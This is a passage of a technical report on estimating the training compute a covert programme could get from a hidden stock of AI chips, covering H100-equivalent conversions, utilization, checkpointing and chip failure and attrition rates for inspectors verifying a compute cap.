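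The H20 and the H200 are both hard to express in H100e because of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory. Nvidia built the H20 for China to comply with US export rules on arithmetic speed, and it counts as only 0.15 H100e. Yet according to IFP it is 20% faster than the H100 at inference. A model writes text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the parameters from memory again. An H100 spends much of that time waiting for data. The H20 has about 20% more bandwidth, which matches the difference in speed.

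The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 1.8 times the memory and 1.4 times the bandwidth. It counts as exactly 1 H100e, although it will finish many jobs sooner than an H100.

The H20's low rating is mostly fair for estimating training compute, because pre-training processes many tokens at once and depends more on arithmetic. But developers also use inference to make models, both to generate artificial training data and in reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model learns from scored attempts at a task. The H100e count understates how useful hidden H20s would be for that work. Peak speed is still a valid upper limit on the FLOP they can perform.

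Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same die and speed, so both count as 0.51 H100e. The 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, while the 950DT, which Huawei aims at training, has 4 TB/s. Epoch AI has also counted Huawei's output by bandwidth. If Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, its 2028 production would equal just under 1 million H100s by arithmetic speed and 2.8 million by bandwidth.

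The links between chips matter because a large model needs many chips working together. The H800, another version for China, has the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links. It counts as 1 H100e, and its slower links do not rule out serious training. IFP notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s. Published link speeds can be hard to compare because makers often add the traffic in both directions. Tom's Hardware lists 784 GB/s for the 910C, while Epoch AI gives 0.4 TB/s in one direction. That one-way speed is less than half of Blackwell's 0.9 TB/s, but at these speeds Huawei connects 384 chips and Nvidia 72.

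Software can matter more than any of these. Huawei's CANN, the counterpart of Nvidia's CUDA, is much less mature. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on site, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. The Ascend chips had a respectable peak speed on paper, so in the formula such problems reduce U, the utilization, not P.

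### From H100e back to operations per second

Public estimates usually come in H100e, while the formula needs FLOP/s. Multiplying by 989 or 1,979 TFLOP/s gives the right answer only for some chips. The table shows four stocks that would each count as 100,000 H100e by Epoch AI's method:

| Stock | Number of chips | Total peak in 16-bit (FLOP/s) | Total peak in 8-bit floating point (FLOP/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
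| H100 | 100,000 | 9.9 × 10^19 | 2.0 × 10^20 |
| A100 | 317,000 | 9.9 × 10^19 | none |
| Ascend 910C, at 780 TFLOP/s | 127,000 | 9.9 × 10^19 | none |
| Rubin | 11,300 | 4.5 × 10^19 | 2.0 × 10^20 |

An inspector who wants an upper limit should use the fastest dense format in which each type of chip can train. That is 16-bit for the A100, 910B and 910C, and 8-bit for the H100 and its successors. If the mix of chips is unknown, 1,979 TFLOP/s per H100e gives a ceiling for training in 8-bit or 16-bit, though it counts any A100s and 910Cs double. This may be too low for Rubin, since Nvidia lists a 4-bit training speed twice as high, and those operations would count in full under MIRI's rule.

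## How much of the peak speed training uses

Training runs chips far below the peak speed listed on their data sheets. The share of the peak that training uses, called the utilization (U), was about a third of the 16-bit peak in two well-documented runs from 2024 and about 13% in one large run from 2026. Nobody outside a hidden project can measure U, so an inspector has to assume a value.

### What the measure counts

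The standard measure is model FLOP utilization (MFU). It divides the operations that the training requires by the operations the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time:

**MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens) ÷ (chips × peak speed × seconds)**

The 6 comes from the counting rule in the opening section: two operations per parameter, times three.

Many current models are mixtures of experts, which divide much of the network into sub-networks (experts) and send each token through only a few of them. For these models the formula uses the *active* parameters, the ones a single token passes through. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but only 37 billion active ones, so using the full number would overstate the arithmetic by a factor of about 18.

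The simple rule omits part of the computation in attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same passage. Many researchers add a term for these comparisons, following the method Google used for its PaLM model in 2022. For Beam, a mixture-of-experts model that the AI company Reflection announced in October 2026, the term would add only about 2% in pre-training, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It matters more for small models and long passages. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) tested a model of about 8 billion parameters on passages of 8,192 tokens, and there the term makes up 22% of the count. Two teams with equally efficient clusters can publish noticeably different MFUs if only one of them includes the term.

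The peak speed in the denominator also has to match the one used for P. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) divides by the 16-bit peak even when the chips train in 8-bit, and warns that the result is not utilization of the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high. An inspector who multiplies a published 35% measured this way by the H100's 8-bit speed gets twice the true compute.

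Monitoring software shows a different percentage, usually called GPU utilization. It is the share of time the chip was running any program, even one that used few of its arithmetic units. A chip that spends most of each second waiting for data can have nearly 100% GPU utilization but an MFU of 35%. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that when memory is the bottleneck, GPU utilization may stay high while MFU drops, and power consumption probably won't follow MFU closely. An operator's log showing chips 95% busy therefore doesn't mean that U is 0.95.

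### Steady speed and the average over a run

MFU also depends on the period over which it is measured. Reflection pre-trained Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a version of Blackwell, over 21.9 days. When the run was going smoothly, MFU was 21%. Averaged over all the training steps, including the slow ones after each restart, it was 18%. Only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that counted towards the final model, because the run was interrupted several times and Reflection spent 1.7 days using the cluster for other purposes.

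The formula for training compute needs the run-average utilization, which includes all of this lost time. It can be worked out from Reflection's totals:

- operations required: 6 × 23.4 billion active parameters × 23.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- operations possible at the 16-bit peak: 6,144 chips × 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 1.89 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP
- run-average utilization: about 13%

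That is close to the 14% that comes from multiplying 18% by 77%. Using the steady 21% would overstate the run's compute by more than 60%. Most published MFUs are steady figures or medians, so they need to be lowered to account for lost time before they go into the formula. Some leave out even more time. For Google's chips, *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) divides by only the time the chips spent executing the model's arithmetic, which excludes much of the waiting.

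### Where the speed goes inside one site

Much of the loss occurs because chips calculate much faster than they can fetch numbers. The table is for a Blackwell chip with a 16-bit peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s. The memory and in-rack speeds come from *LatentMoE* (2026), and the speed between racks comes from Reflection's cluster. The last column shows how many operations the chip must perform on each number it receives to keep its arithmetic units busy.

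| Where the numbers come from | Speed | 16-bit numbers per second | Operations needed per number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chip's own memory | 8 TB/s | 4 trillion | about 560 |
| Another chip in the same rack | 0.9 TB/s each way | 450 billion | 5,000 |
| A chip in another rack | 400 Gbps (0.05 TB/s) | 25 billion | 90,000 |

Training can come close to these ratios only because it consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which uses each number thousands of times. Simpler steps, such as adding two lists, use each number once and leave most of the chip idle. Engineers reduce this idle time by fusing several small steps into one program, so that intermediate results don't have to go to memory and back.

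Memory can also be too small to hold all the intermediate results, so the chips discard some and recalculate them when needed. The repeated operations keep the chips busy but do not count towards MFU.

Splitting a model among chips causes more idle time. Engineers often put successive layers on different groups of chips and pass the text from group to group, as on an assembly line. The last groups wait for work at the start of each training step, and the first groups finish before the step ends. With p groups and n portions of text per step, the idle share is (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n). Huawei's *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports that about 30% of the time was idle when eight groups trained a model of 135 billion parameters, which corresponds to 16 portions (7 ÷ 23). Huawei then cut each group's layers into six slices and sent the text through the groups six times. This effectively raised n to 96 and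 lowered the idle share to 6.8% (7 ÷ 103).

Mixture-of-experts models also lose speed because some experts receive more tokens than others. Each chip holds a few experts, and the rest of the cluster has to wait for the busiest chip. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei's engineers trained a model with 718 billion parameters. They predicted the load on each expert and moved experts between chips to even it out, which raised MFU by about 10% in relative terms. All their changes together raised MFU from 18.9% to 30.0%. Much of that gain came from preventing the servers' ordinary processors, which send instructions to the AI chips, from delaying the work.

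### Slow networks and mixed chips

Rahman says 400 gigabits per second (Gbps) or more is standard for connections in modern data centres. An example shows why training needs such speeds. Suppose 100 servers, each with eight H100s, train a model with 20 billion parameters. Each server holds a full copy of the model and processes 131,000 tokens per step, which takes about 5 seconds at 40% of peak. The servers must then average their corrections to the model before the next step. At two bytes per parameter, each chip sends about 10 GB with the usual method.

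| Link speed per chip | Time for the exchange | Speed that remains if the chips wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 Gbps | 0.2 s | 96% |
| 200 Gbps | 0.4 s | 93% |
| 100 Gbps | 0.8 s | 86% |
| 10 Gbps | 8 s | 38% |
| 1 Gbps | 80 s | 6% |

Chips can do some of the calculation during the exchange, and if the two overlapped completely, the 10 Gbps cluster would keep 62% of its speed instead of 38%. In practice, a slow network would reduce speed more than the table suggests. Larger models do not fit in one server, so servers also have to exchange results in the middle of each step. In a bigger cluster, each server also usually gets less text per step, so the exchange takes up a larger share of the step.

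Mixture-of-experts models need especially heavy communication between chips, because each token has to reach the chips that hold its experts in layer after layer. Reflection kept this traffic within single racks during pre-training, and Huawei rearranged it to keep most of it within single servers. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, are easier to spread across chips. Huawei trained one, Pangu Ultra, at 52% of peak speed with only 200 Gbps links between servers.

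A covert programme with complete servers but only ordinary office networking between them would therefore lose most of its speed if it trained in the usual way. "Training across separate sites with little communication" covers methods that exchange results less often. Even with good hardware, the chips have to be close together on the network. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), assigning a job to random servers in a 512-chip cluster can make it two to three times slower.

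A stock collected over several years will also contain chips of different speeds. If half of the chips are A100s (312 TFLOP/s) and half are H100s (989 TFLOP/s) and each gets the same amount of work, the H100s finish early and wait. Each pair then runs at 2 × 312 = 624 TFLOP/s out of a possible 1,301, so the mixture loses 52% of its peak before any other losses. Giving the H100s about three times as much work would avoid most of this, but it takes careful planning because both chips may have the same 80 GB of memory. *HAPMoE* (2026) presents software that plans such divisions automatically for clusters of Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips. An operator without such software could avoid the waiting by keeping each generation in its own cluster and giving the older chips other work. Those chips would then belong in the share S that does not reach the main model.

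### Two runs from 2024

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3 are useful for calibration because their developers published both the FLOP and the chip-hours. Rahman lists 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama and 3.3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3. Dividing each figure by six times the model's active parameters gives 15.6 trillion and 14.9 trillion tokens, which are plausible amounts of text for models of that year.

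Meta reported about 30.8 million H100-hours. At the 16-bit peak, these could have produced

30.8 million × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP,

so the run-average utilization was about 35%. This input is easy to get wrong. Rahman mentions 419 hardware failures on 16,384 H100s over 54 days, and those 54 days would make only 21 million chip-hours and a utilization of 50%. But they are the period over which Meta counted failures, and the run was longer. At 30.8 million chip-hours, a cluster of that size would have run for 78 days.

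DeepSeek reported about 2.79 million GPU-hours on H800s, whose peak speed is also 989 TFLOP/s, so the same calculation gives about 33%. But DeepSeek trained largely in 8-bit, and the figure is 17% when compared with the 8-bit peak. The reported hours cover only the final run. The section "How much of the compute goes into one training run" covers the rest of DeepSeek's computing.

| Run | FLOP | Chip-hours | Utilization of 16-bit peak | Utilization of 8-bit peak |
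| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 30.8 million (H100) | 35% | trained in 16-bit |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.79 million (H800) | 33% | 17% |

If the published hours leave out idle time, the runs' true averages were lower. Both runs also used Nvidia's previous generation of chips, so they are weak evidence of how well developers use newer ones.

### Blackwell racks and Ascend chips

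Benchmarks suggest that Blackwell chips can reach at least as high a share of their peak speed as H100s. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports a training benchmark modelled on DeepSeek-V3 that ran at 368 TFLOP/s per H100, 1,048 per GB200 and 1,233 per GB300. Nvidia's dense 16-bit peak for a rack of 72 GB200s is 180,000 TFLOP/s, or 2,500 per chip. The benchmark reached about 37% of peak on the H100, 42% on the GB200 and 49% on the GB300, or 55% on the GB300 with the lower peak of 2,250 that Reflection uses. These results are closer to a ceiling than to what a real run achieves, because they come from speed tests in which the engineers forced the tokens to spread evenly over the experts, which removes one of the main losses.

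Beam's training run fell far below that ceiling. It needed almost exactly as many operations as DeepSeek-V3's, but took 3.2 million GB300-hours compared with 2.79 million H800-hours. Each GB300 averaged about 290 TFLOP/s and each H800 about 330, although the GB300's peak is more than twice as high. Part of the reason is that Beam trained mainly in 16-bit precision. An inspector who knows that a hidden stock consists of newer chips therefore cannot assume that it will deliver proportionally more training.

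Long passages reduced Beam's utilization further. In a later stage of training, the median MFU was 13.7% with passages of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. Some of that drop comes from the counting rule, because Reflection leaves attention out of its count and attention takes up more of the work as passages get longer.

Training on older chips also falls short of peak speed. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports medians of 19% to 21% of peak for small Turkish-language models trained on H100s at a Spanish supercomputing centre, even after excluding time spent saving and testing the model.

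Huawei reports higher figures for its own chips, at 52% for Pangu Ultra on 8,192 Ascends and 30% for Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000, but a check does not fully support the second. The MoE model has 39 billion active parameters and processed 1.46 million tokens per second. By the simple rule, that makes 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 57 TFLOP/s per chip, which is 18% of the Ascend 910B's peak of 320 TFLOP/s. Huawei evidently used a fuller count of operations, a lower peak or both. Including attention would explain some of the gap. If Huawei calculated Pangu Ultra's figure in the same way, the simple rule would give less than 52% for that model too.

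The peak speed of Ascend chips is uncertain. The logs behind *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), from Huawei's newer A3 system, imply about 353 TFLOP/s per chip, while half of a 910C would be 390 TFLOP/s if a full 910C peaks at 780. Choosing one peak over the other changes an Ascend MFU by about a tenth.

| Run or test | Chips | What the figure covers | Share of 16-bit peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1-405B, 2024 | H100 | whole run | 35% |
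| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | H800 | whole run | 33% |
| Pangu Ultra, 2025 | Ascend | Huawei's figure | 52% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 2025 | Ascend | Huawei's figure | 30% (18% by the simple rule) |
| Mecellem, 2026 | H100 | median during training | 19–21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, 2026 | GB200 | speed test | 42% |
| Beam, 2026 | GB300 | whole pre-training run | 13% |

### A range for a hidden project

A covert operator would probably do worse than Meta or DeepSeek. Even Huawei's own engineers started at 18.9% of peak speed on Huawei's chips, and a secret project would have fewer people to draw on. It also could not count on the chip maker's help with hardware it was not supposed to have. Software for Huawei's Ascend chips has caused serious trouble even for DeepSeek, and Patel and colleagues report that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. Mixed chips and improvised networks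 would add losses that did not affect any of the runs in the table.

On the other hand, a state can assign its best engineers to the project, and some of them may have worked on runs like these. They could also build on existing work, since Huawei and Reflection both used Megatron, Nvidia's openly available training software, as a base and described many of their improvements in public. Huawei's methods from Pangu Ultra MoE also carried over to a smaller model, where they raised MFU by 35% in relative terms, according to *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025). On Aurora, an American supercomputer with Intel chips, custom software made training up to 1.71 times faster, according to *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026). Work on Ascends has also progressed since DeepSeek's difficulties. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6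 trillion parameters, on a Huawei system of 384 chips.

The argument for normal utilization is stronger for a large state programme with proper clusters, because a run of many months leaves time to fix the worst inefficiencies. A reasonable central value for the average over the run is therefore 30% of the 16-bit peak, slightly below the two 2024 runs. The range should go from 10%, a little worse than Beam, to 45%, roughly what Huawei's 52% would become if interruptions took up a tenth or more of the time. For a mixture-of-experts model on Ascends, 20% is a better central value.

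These percentages apply to the 16-bit peak even if the chips train in 8-bit. An inspector who starts from the 8-bit peak should halve them. Scher and colleagues assume 50% of the 8-bit peak for their 16-chip limit, which is 990 TFLOP/s per H100, or 2.7 times the speed in the Megatron benchmark. At the benchmark's speed, 16 H100s would take 5.4 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, rather than the two years they estimate.

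At 10% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would take 28 hours to reach the same ceiling. At 45%, they would take 6 hours. Over a full year, they would perform 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 10% and 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP at 45%, a 4.5-fold difference from this factor alone.

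## Chip failures, from interrupted runs to a shrinking stock

AI chips fail often, but most of them work again after a reset. Such a failure stops a training run for a few minutes and lowers U, the utilization. Much more rarely, a chip fails for good, which reduces N, the number of chips running. Public estimates often mistake the rate at which training stops for the rate at which chips fail for good. The difference is large. Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, logged 14,821 critical errors on its 448 A100s in 895 days. The operators replaced four of the chips, according to *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025).

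### How often a run stops

In ordinary training all the chips finish each step together, so one faulty chip can stop the whole job. The best-known record comes from Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports 466 interruptions during 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Meta had planned 47 of them, for example to upgrade firmware, and the other 419 were unexpected. About 78% of the unexpected ones came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Dividing the chip-hours by the unexpected interruptions gives

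16,384 chips × 54 days × 24 hours ÷ 419 ≈ 50,000 chip-hours per interruption.

A cluster of 16,384 chips was interrupted every three hours, which works out to one interruption per chip in almost six years. Automatic systems handled nearly all of the interruptions, and engineers had to do substantial work on only three.

Other jobs have had very different rates. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta job on 1,024 chips that failed every 7.9 hours. Meta's earlier OPT-175B model needed more than 105 restarts on 992 A100s, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). The lowest rate comes from newer work at Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a job with about 32,000 chips. The table assumes eight chips per server for that job.

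| Job | Chips | Time between interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta job cited in *TrainMover* | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 8,100 |
| OPT-175B | 992 | 14 hours | 14,000 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 50,000 |
| Meta's recurring job, 2026 | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 |

The rate per chip varies tenfold, and experience explains part of that variation. Faulty GPU computation used to be the leading cause of interruptions at Meta, but it fell to fourth place after engineers fixed particular faults and began aggressively removing malfunctioning chips. Memory faults are now the leading cause. A hidden programme with second-hand chips and a new team would probably start with a rate nearer the high end of the range than the low end.

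### Saving the model's state

To avoid starting again after every interruption, engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters and the running averages that training needs. After a failure, they replace the faulty server, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since then. Saving more often leaves less work to repeat but takes more time away from training.

Let c be the time one save takes, m the average time between interruptions and x the training time between saves. As a share of productive training time, the extra time is

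c ÷ x + x ÷ (2m).

The first term is the cost of saving. The second is the cost of repeated work: a failure comes on average halfway between two saves and so wastes x ÷ 2, and there are 1 ÷ m failures per hour. Setting the derivative, −c ÷ x² + 1 ÷ (2m), to zero gives the best interval:

**x = √(2 × c × m)**

At that interval the extra time is √(2c ÷ m). Erben and Erdil (2024) derive the formula in Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* and note that Young published an equivalent one in 1974.

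For Llama 3.1-405B, a checkpoint holds three four-byte numbers for each of the 405 billion parameters, or 4,860 GB. Meta's storage could absorb 2 TB per second, so a save took about 2.4 seconds. With an interruption every 10,990 seconds, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 2.43 × 10,990) ≈ 231 seconds, and the extra time is 2.1%. The next table repeats the calculation for the same model on smaller and larger clusters, at 50,000 chip-hours per interruption. The last two columns assume storage 25 times slower, which a makeshift site might well have, so a save takes about a minute.

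| Chips | Time between interruptions | Best interval, 2.4 s per save | Extra time | Best interval, 1 min per save | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 50 hours | 16 min | 0.5% | 77 min | 2.6% |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 3.9 min | 2.1% | 19 min | 10% |
| 100,000 | 30 min | 1.6 min | 5.2% | 7.7 min | 26% |

Slow storage can therefore waste more training time than the failures themselves. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites real cases where checkpointing takes 12% to 43% of training time, and where saves to remote storage can last 30 to 40 minutes every three hours.

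The formula leaves out the time needed to restart. Epoch AI estimates this at about 5 minutes for Llama 3.1, which adds 2.7% when the run stops every three hours. Restarts, saving and repeated work together add about 5%. This fits Meta's report of more than 90% effective training time, since planned maintenance also stopped the run at least once a day.

The run-average utilization already includes all of this lost time, but not spare servers. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training an openly documented language model on 60 servers, with four more in reserve because hardware trouble came almost every week. A utilization figure for the 60 working servers leaves out the four spares, so the inspector has to subtract them from N, which lowers it by about 6%. Cui and colleagues project that a job needs about 5% extra servers to stay available 99.9% of the time. Epoch AI expects a much smaller share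 at very large scale, 480 spares for 125,000 servers (about 0.4%), if each replacement takes a day.

### Whether failures limit the size of a run

Erben and Erdil argue that hardware failures do not put a practical limit on the size of training runs. Larger clusters fail more often, so at some size the time between failures shrinks to the time it takes to save a checkpoint. For Llama 3.1's checkpoint, that happens at roughly 70 million chips. If each chip's state is saved in the memory of four other chips instead of in central storage, a save takes 0.32 seconds and the limit rises to about 560 million chips. The risk is that all the copies are lost at once. For 1,000 chips running for 60 days, they calculate that this would happen in one run out of 533 with two copies and in one out of 2.3 billion with three.

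Their calculation omits restart time, and restarts caused trouble when Meta went from 32,000 chips to 100,000. Setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The whole restart took up to 10 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at 18 minutes for 100,000 chips, which leaves 8 productive minutes out of 18, or 44%. To reduce this loss, Meta divided the cluster into replicas, each with a full copy of the model. When a server fails, only its replica restarts while the others continue. This reduced the stall to 3 minutes and raised the productive share to 80%.

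The 18-minute figure is hard to reconcile with the same team's data from the smaller job. At 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop every 50 minutes, and the old method would already keep it productive 80% of the time. Either the larger cluster was much less reliable per chip or the two figures measure different things. Erben and Erdil's conclusion holds either way, though a large cluster may need a lot of engineering to achieve the result they describe. A hidden programme can reduce the problem by spreading its chips over smaller sites, because each site stops less often and some low-communication methods tolerate the loss of part of the hardware, as Rahman notes.

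Newer hardware also comes in larger units. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 chips in one rack through a shared copper backplane, so a fault there can affect many more chips than a fault in an eight-chip server. Patel and Nishball wrote in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (August 2025) that nobody had yet completed a large training run on these racks, that the backplane remained unreliable even after long testing, and that the tools for finding faults in it were poor. They expected rapid improvement. Reflection has since trained Beam on the closely related GB300, though with several interruptions.

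### Errors that stop nothing

Some faulty chips keep running but return wrong numbers, a problem called silent data corruption. Meta (2025) finds such faults in about one device per thousand. The faults can depend on the data, the voltage, the temperature and the age of the chip, so a test may miss them.

Silent errors take up little computing time but a lot of experts' time. In Meta's job on 32,000 chips, 37 of the 678 interruptions came from numerical problems. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Meta now runs the same small training job repeatedly on a suspect server, with all randomness removed, and compares the results, since a healthy server gives the same result every time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*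 (2025) reports that ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines behind one such error.

A programme without such tools might train for weeks on corrupted numbers before noticing, and would then have to go back to an old checkpoint. The formula for training compute would still include the operations the chips performed in those weeks, although they added nothing to the final model.

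### Why chips die

Temperature changes are one cause of chip failure. A chip heats up under load and cools when a job stops, and the repeated expansion and contraction can break the contact between the chip and its board. Memory faults are another cause. The A100 and the H100 have 512 spare rows of memory and switch one in when a row goes bad, but an H100 that has used up its spares can no longer repair itself this way. Delta's H100s have 96 GB of memory and its A100s have 40 GB, with the same number of spare rows, and the H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip-hour. Both of the H100s that Delta's operators replaced had memory faults, while all four of the A100s they replaced had failed to start up.

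Chips also wear out. Meta reports that a device may start failing its checks only after months of use. Failure rates also tend to be high at first, when manufacturing flaws and installation mistakes appear. Epoch AI warns that this makes it hard to tell whether a published rate is typical.

### What the published failure rates count

Annual failure rates for data-centre chips range from under 1% to 100%, mostly because the people who publish them count different things.

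| Basis | What it counts | Annual rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delta, 448 A100s over 895 days | four chips replaced | 0.4% |
| Delta, 608 H100s over 146 days | two chips replaced | 0.8% |
| Delta, the same H100s | eight failures to switch in a spare memory row | 3.3% |
| *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* | an estimate of permanent failures | about 4% |
| Meta's Llama 3 run, extrapolated by Tom's Hardware | interruptions caused by GPUs and their memory | 9% |
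| Training of the BLOOM model, 384 chips | one to two GPU failures a week | 14–27% |
| Unnamed Google architect | a claimed life of one to three years | 33–100% |

The Delta replacements are the only direct count of chips that had to be removed. They probably understate the losses in a training cluster, because Delta's chips were busy only 41% to 51% of the time. There were also only two replacements, which, by the usual statistics for rare events, is compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 3%.

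Delta's record does not support using the 3.3% figure for memory rows as a minimum for permanent failures, as *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, a web page without a named author, does. Delta had eight such events but only two replacements, because one chip can have several events and many chips keep working after the faulty memory is closed off.

The 9% comes from Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, and the arithmetic is easy to repeat. Meta attributed 148 interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to their memory, and

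(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9% a year.

This would be the death rate only if every interruption had destroyed a chip. Shilov also multiplies the 9% by three to get 27% after three years, but the yearly loss falls as the stock shrinks, so the right figure is 24%. Meta's count is still useful as an upper limit, because a chip that dies during training interrupts the run, so the number of dead chips cannot be much higher than the number of interruptions that GPUs caused. Meta attributed 58.7% of the 419 interruptions, or about 246, to GPU problems of all kinds, which is equivalent to 10% of the chips a year.

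Tom's Hardware could not verify the architect's identity, and the same reasoning makes his claim implausible for new chips. If a third of Meta's chips had died each year, the cluster would have lost about 800 in 54 days, more than three times the number of interruptions that GPUs caused. The claim could still be true of old chips if they wear out rapidly after two or three years, which 54 days of Meta's data cannot rule out. Delta's A100s showed no such rise in failures in almost two and a half years, though they ran under a lighter load.

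The BLOOM figure, from *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), is for 384 chips, and a reset may have fixed some of those "failures". It still suggests that a small cluster can have a much higher failure rate than Meta's.

For new chips in proper data centres, the permanent failure rate is between about 0.5% and 10% a year. A reasonable central value is 3%, and 9% is a cautious figure for heavy use without the manufacturer's help. A rate of 20% would apply to chips that had been badly treated or were already worn.

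### How fast the stock shrinks

If the attrition rate a stays constant, the number of chips left after t years is

**N(t) = N₀ × e^(−at)**

where N₀ is the number at the start and e is about 2.718. The loss is continuous, so a rate of 20% removes slightly less than a fifth of the stock in the first year. For training compute, the inspector needs the average number of chips over the run, which is N₀ × (1 − e^(−at)) ÷ (at). The table starts from 100,000 chips. Its last column gives the number of spares the owner would need to keep 100,000 running throughout, which is simply a × N₀ × t, provided that spares do not deteriorate in storage.

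| Attrition rate | Years | Chips left | Average over the period | Spares needed to keep 100,000 running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 1 | 97,000 | 98,500 | 3,000 |
| 3% | 2 | 94,200 | 97,100 | 6,000 |
| 3% | 5 | 86,100 | 92,900 | 15,000 |
| 3% | 10 | 74,100 | 86,400 | 30,000 |
| 9% | 1 | 91,400 | 95,600 | 9,000 |
| 9% | 2 | 83,500 | 91,500 | 18,000 |
| 9% | 5 | 63,800 | 80,500 | 45,000 |
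| 9% | 10 | 40,700 | 65,900 | 90,000 |
| 20% | 1 | 81,900 | 90,600 | 20,000 |
| 20% | 2 | 67,000 | 82,400 | 40,000 |
| 20% | 5 | 36,800 | 63,200 | 100,000 |
| 20% | 10 | 13,500 | 43,200 | 200,000 |

Attrition matters little for runs of up to two years. Even a 20% annual rate lowers the average number of working chips over two years by 18%, while the uncertainty in utilization alone changes the result 4.5-fold. Over five or ten years, attrition becomes one of the larger factors, but a constant rate is also least reliable in those rows because nobody has published failure data for H100s that old. Attrition also affects how long a hidden project should run, which is covered in "How the risk of discovery limits a run".

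Keeping some of a fixed stock of chips as spares does not add to the compute. Suppose the owner of 100,000 chips runs 90,000 and keeps 10,000 in reserve. If 9% of the running chips fail each year, the reserve lasts about 15 months. After two years 84,000 chips are running, almost the same as if all 100,000 had run from the start, and the cluster has done 3% less work. But the cluster stays the same size while the reserve lasts, which makes training easier.

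If electricity is the limit, a programme can keep spare chips without reducing its compute. In the earlier example, a programme had acquired 100,000 H100s but could power only 60,000. The other 40,000 would replace every failed chip for more than seven years at an annual failure rate of 9%, or for more than three years at 20%. N would stay at 60,000 throughout, so an inspector who applied the attrition formula would underestimate the compute.

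### Three different lifetimes

A chip's physical life ends when it breaks beyond repair. At a permanent failure rate of 3% a year, 89% of a stock would still work after four years, and at 9%, 70% would.

Accounting life is the period over which a company spreads a chip's purchase price in its books. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* reports that large cloud companies use five to six years for GPUs, and that Google's own AI chips are still fully used after seven to eight years. Accounting life depends on what a company expects its equipment to earn and what accounting rules allow, so it is a poor guide to when chips break.

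Chips become obsolete when newer ones make them uncompetitive. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) finds that past generations of AI chips were used to train frontier models for about four years on average. If that pattern holds, Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, would remain useful at the frontier throughout 2026. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips. IFP expects the period to shorten because Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year instead of every two or three.

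The four years describe competition between companies that can buy better chips, so they are no reason to assume that a hidden stock becomes useless after that time. A state that breaks a training cap does not need the newest hardware, because the cap is a fixed number of FLOP and a working five-year-old H100 is as fast as a new one. If the agreement also stops other countries from building larger clusters, old chips stay competitive for longer.

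### Keeping chips alive without the manufacturer

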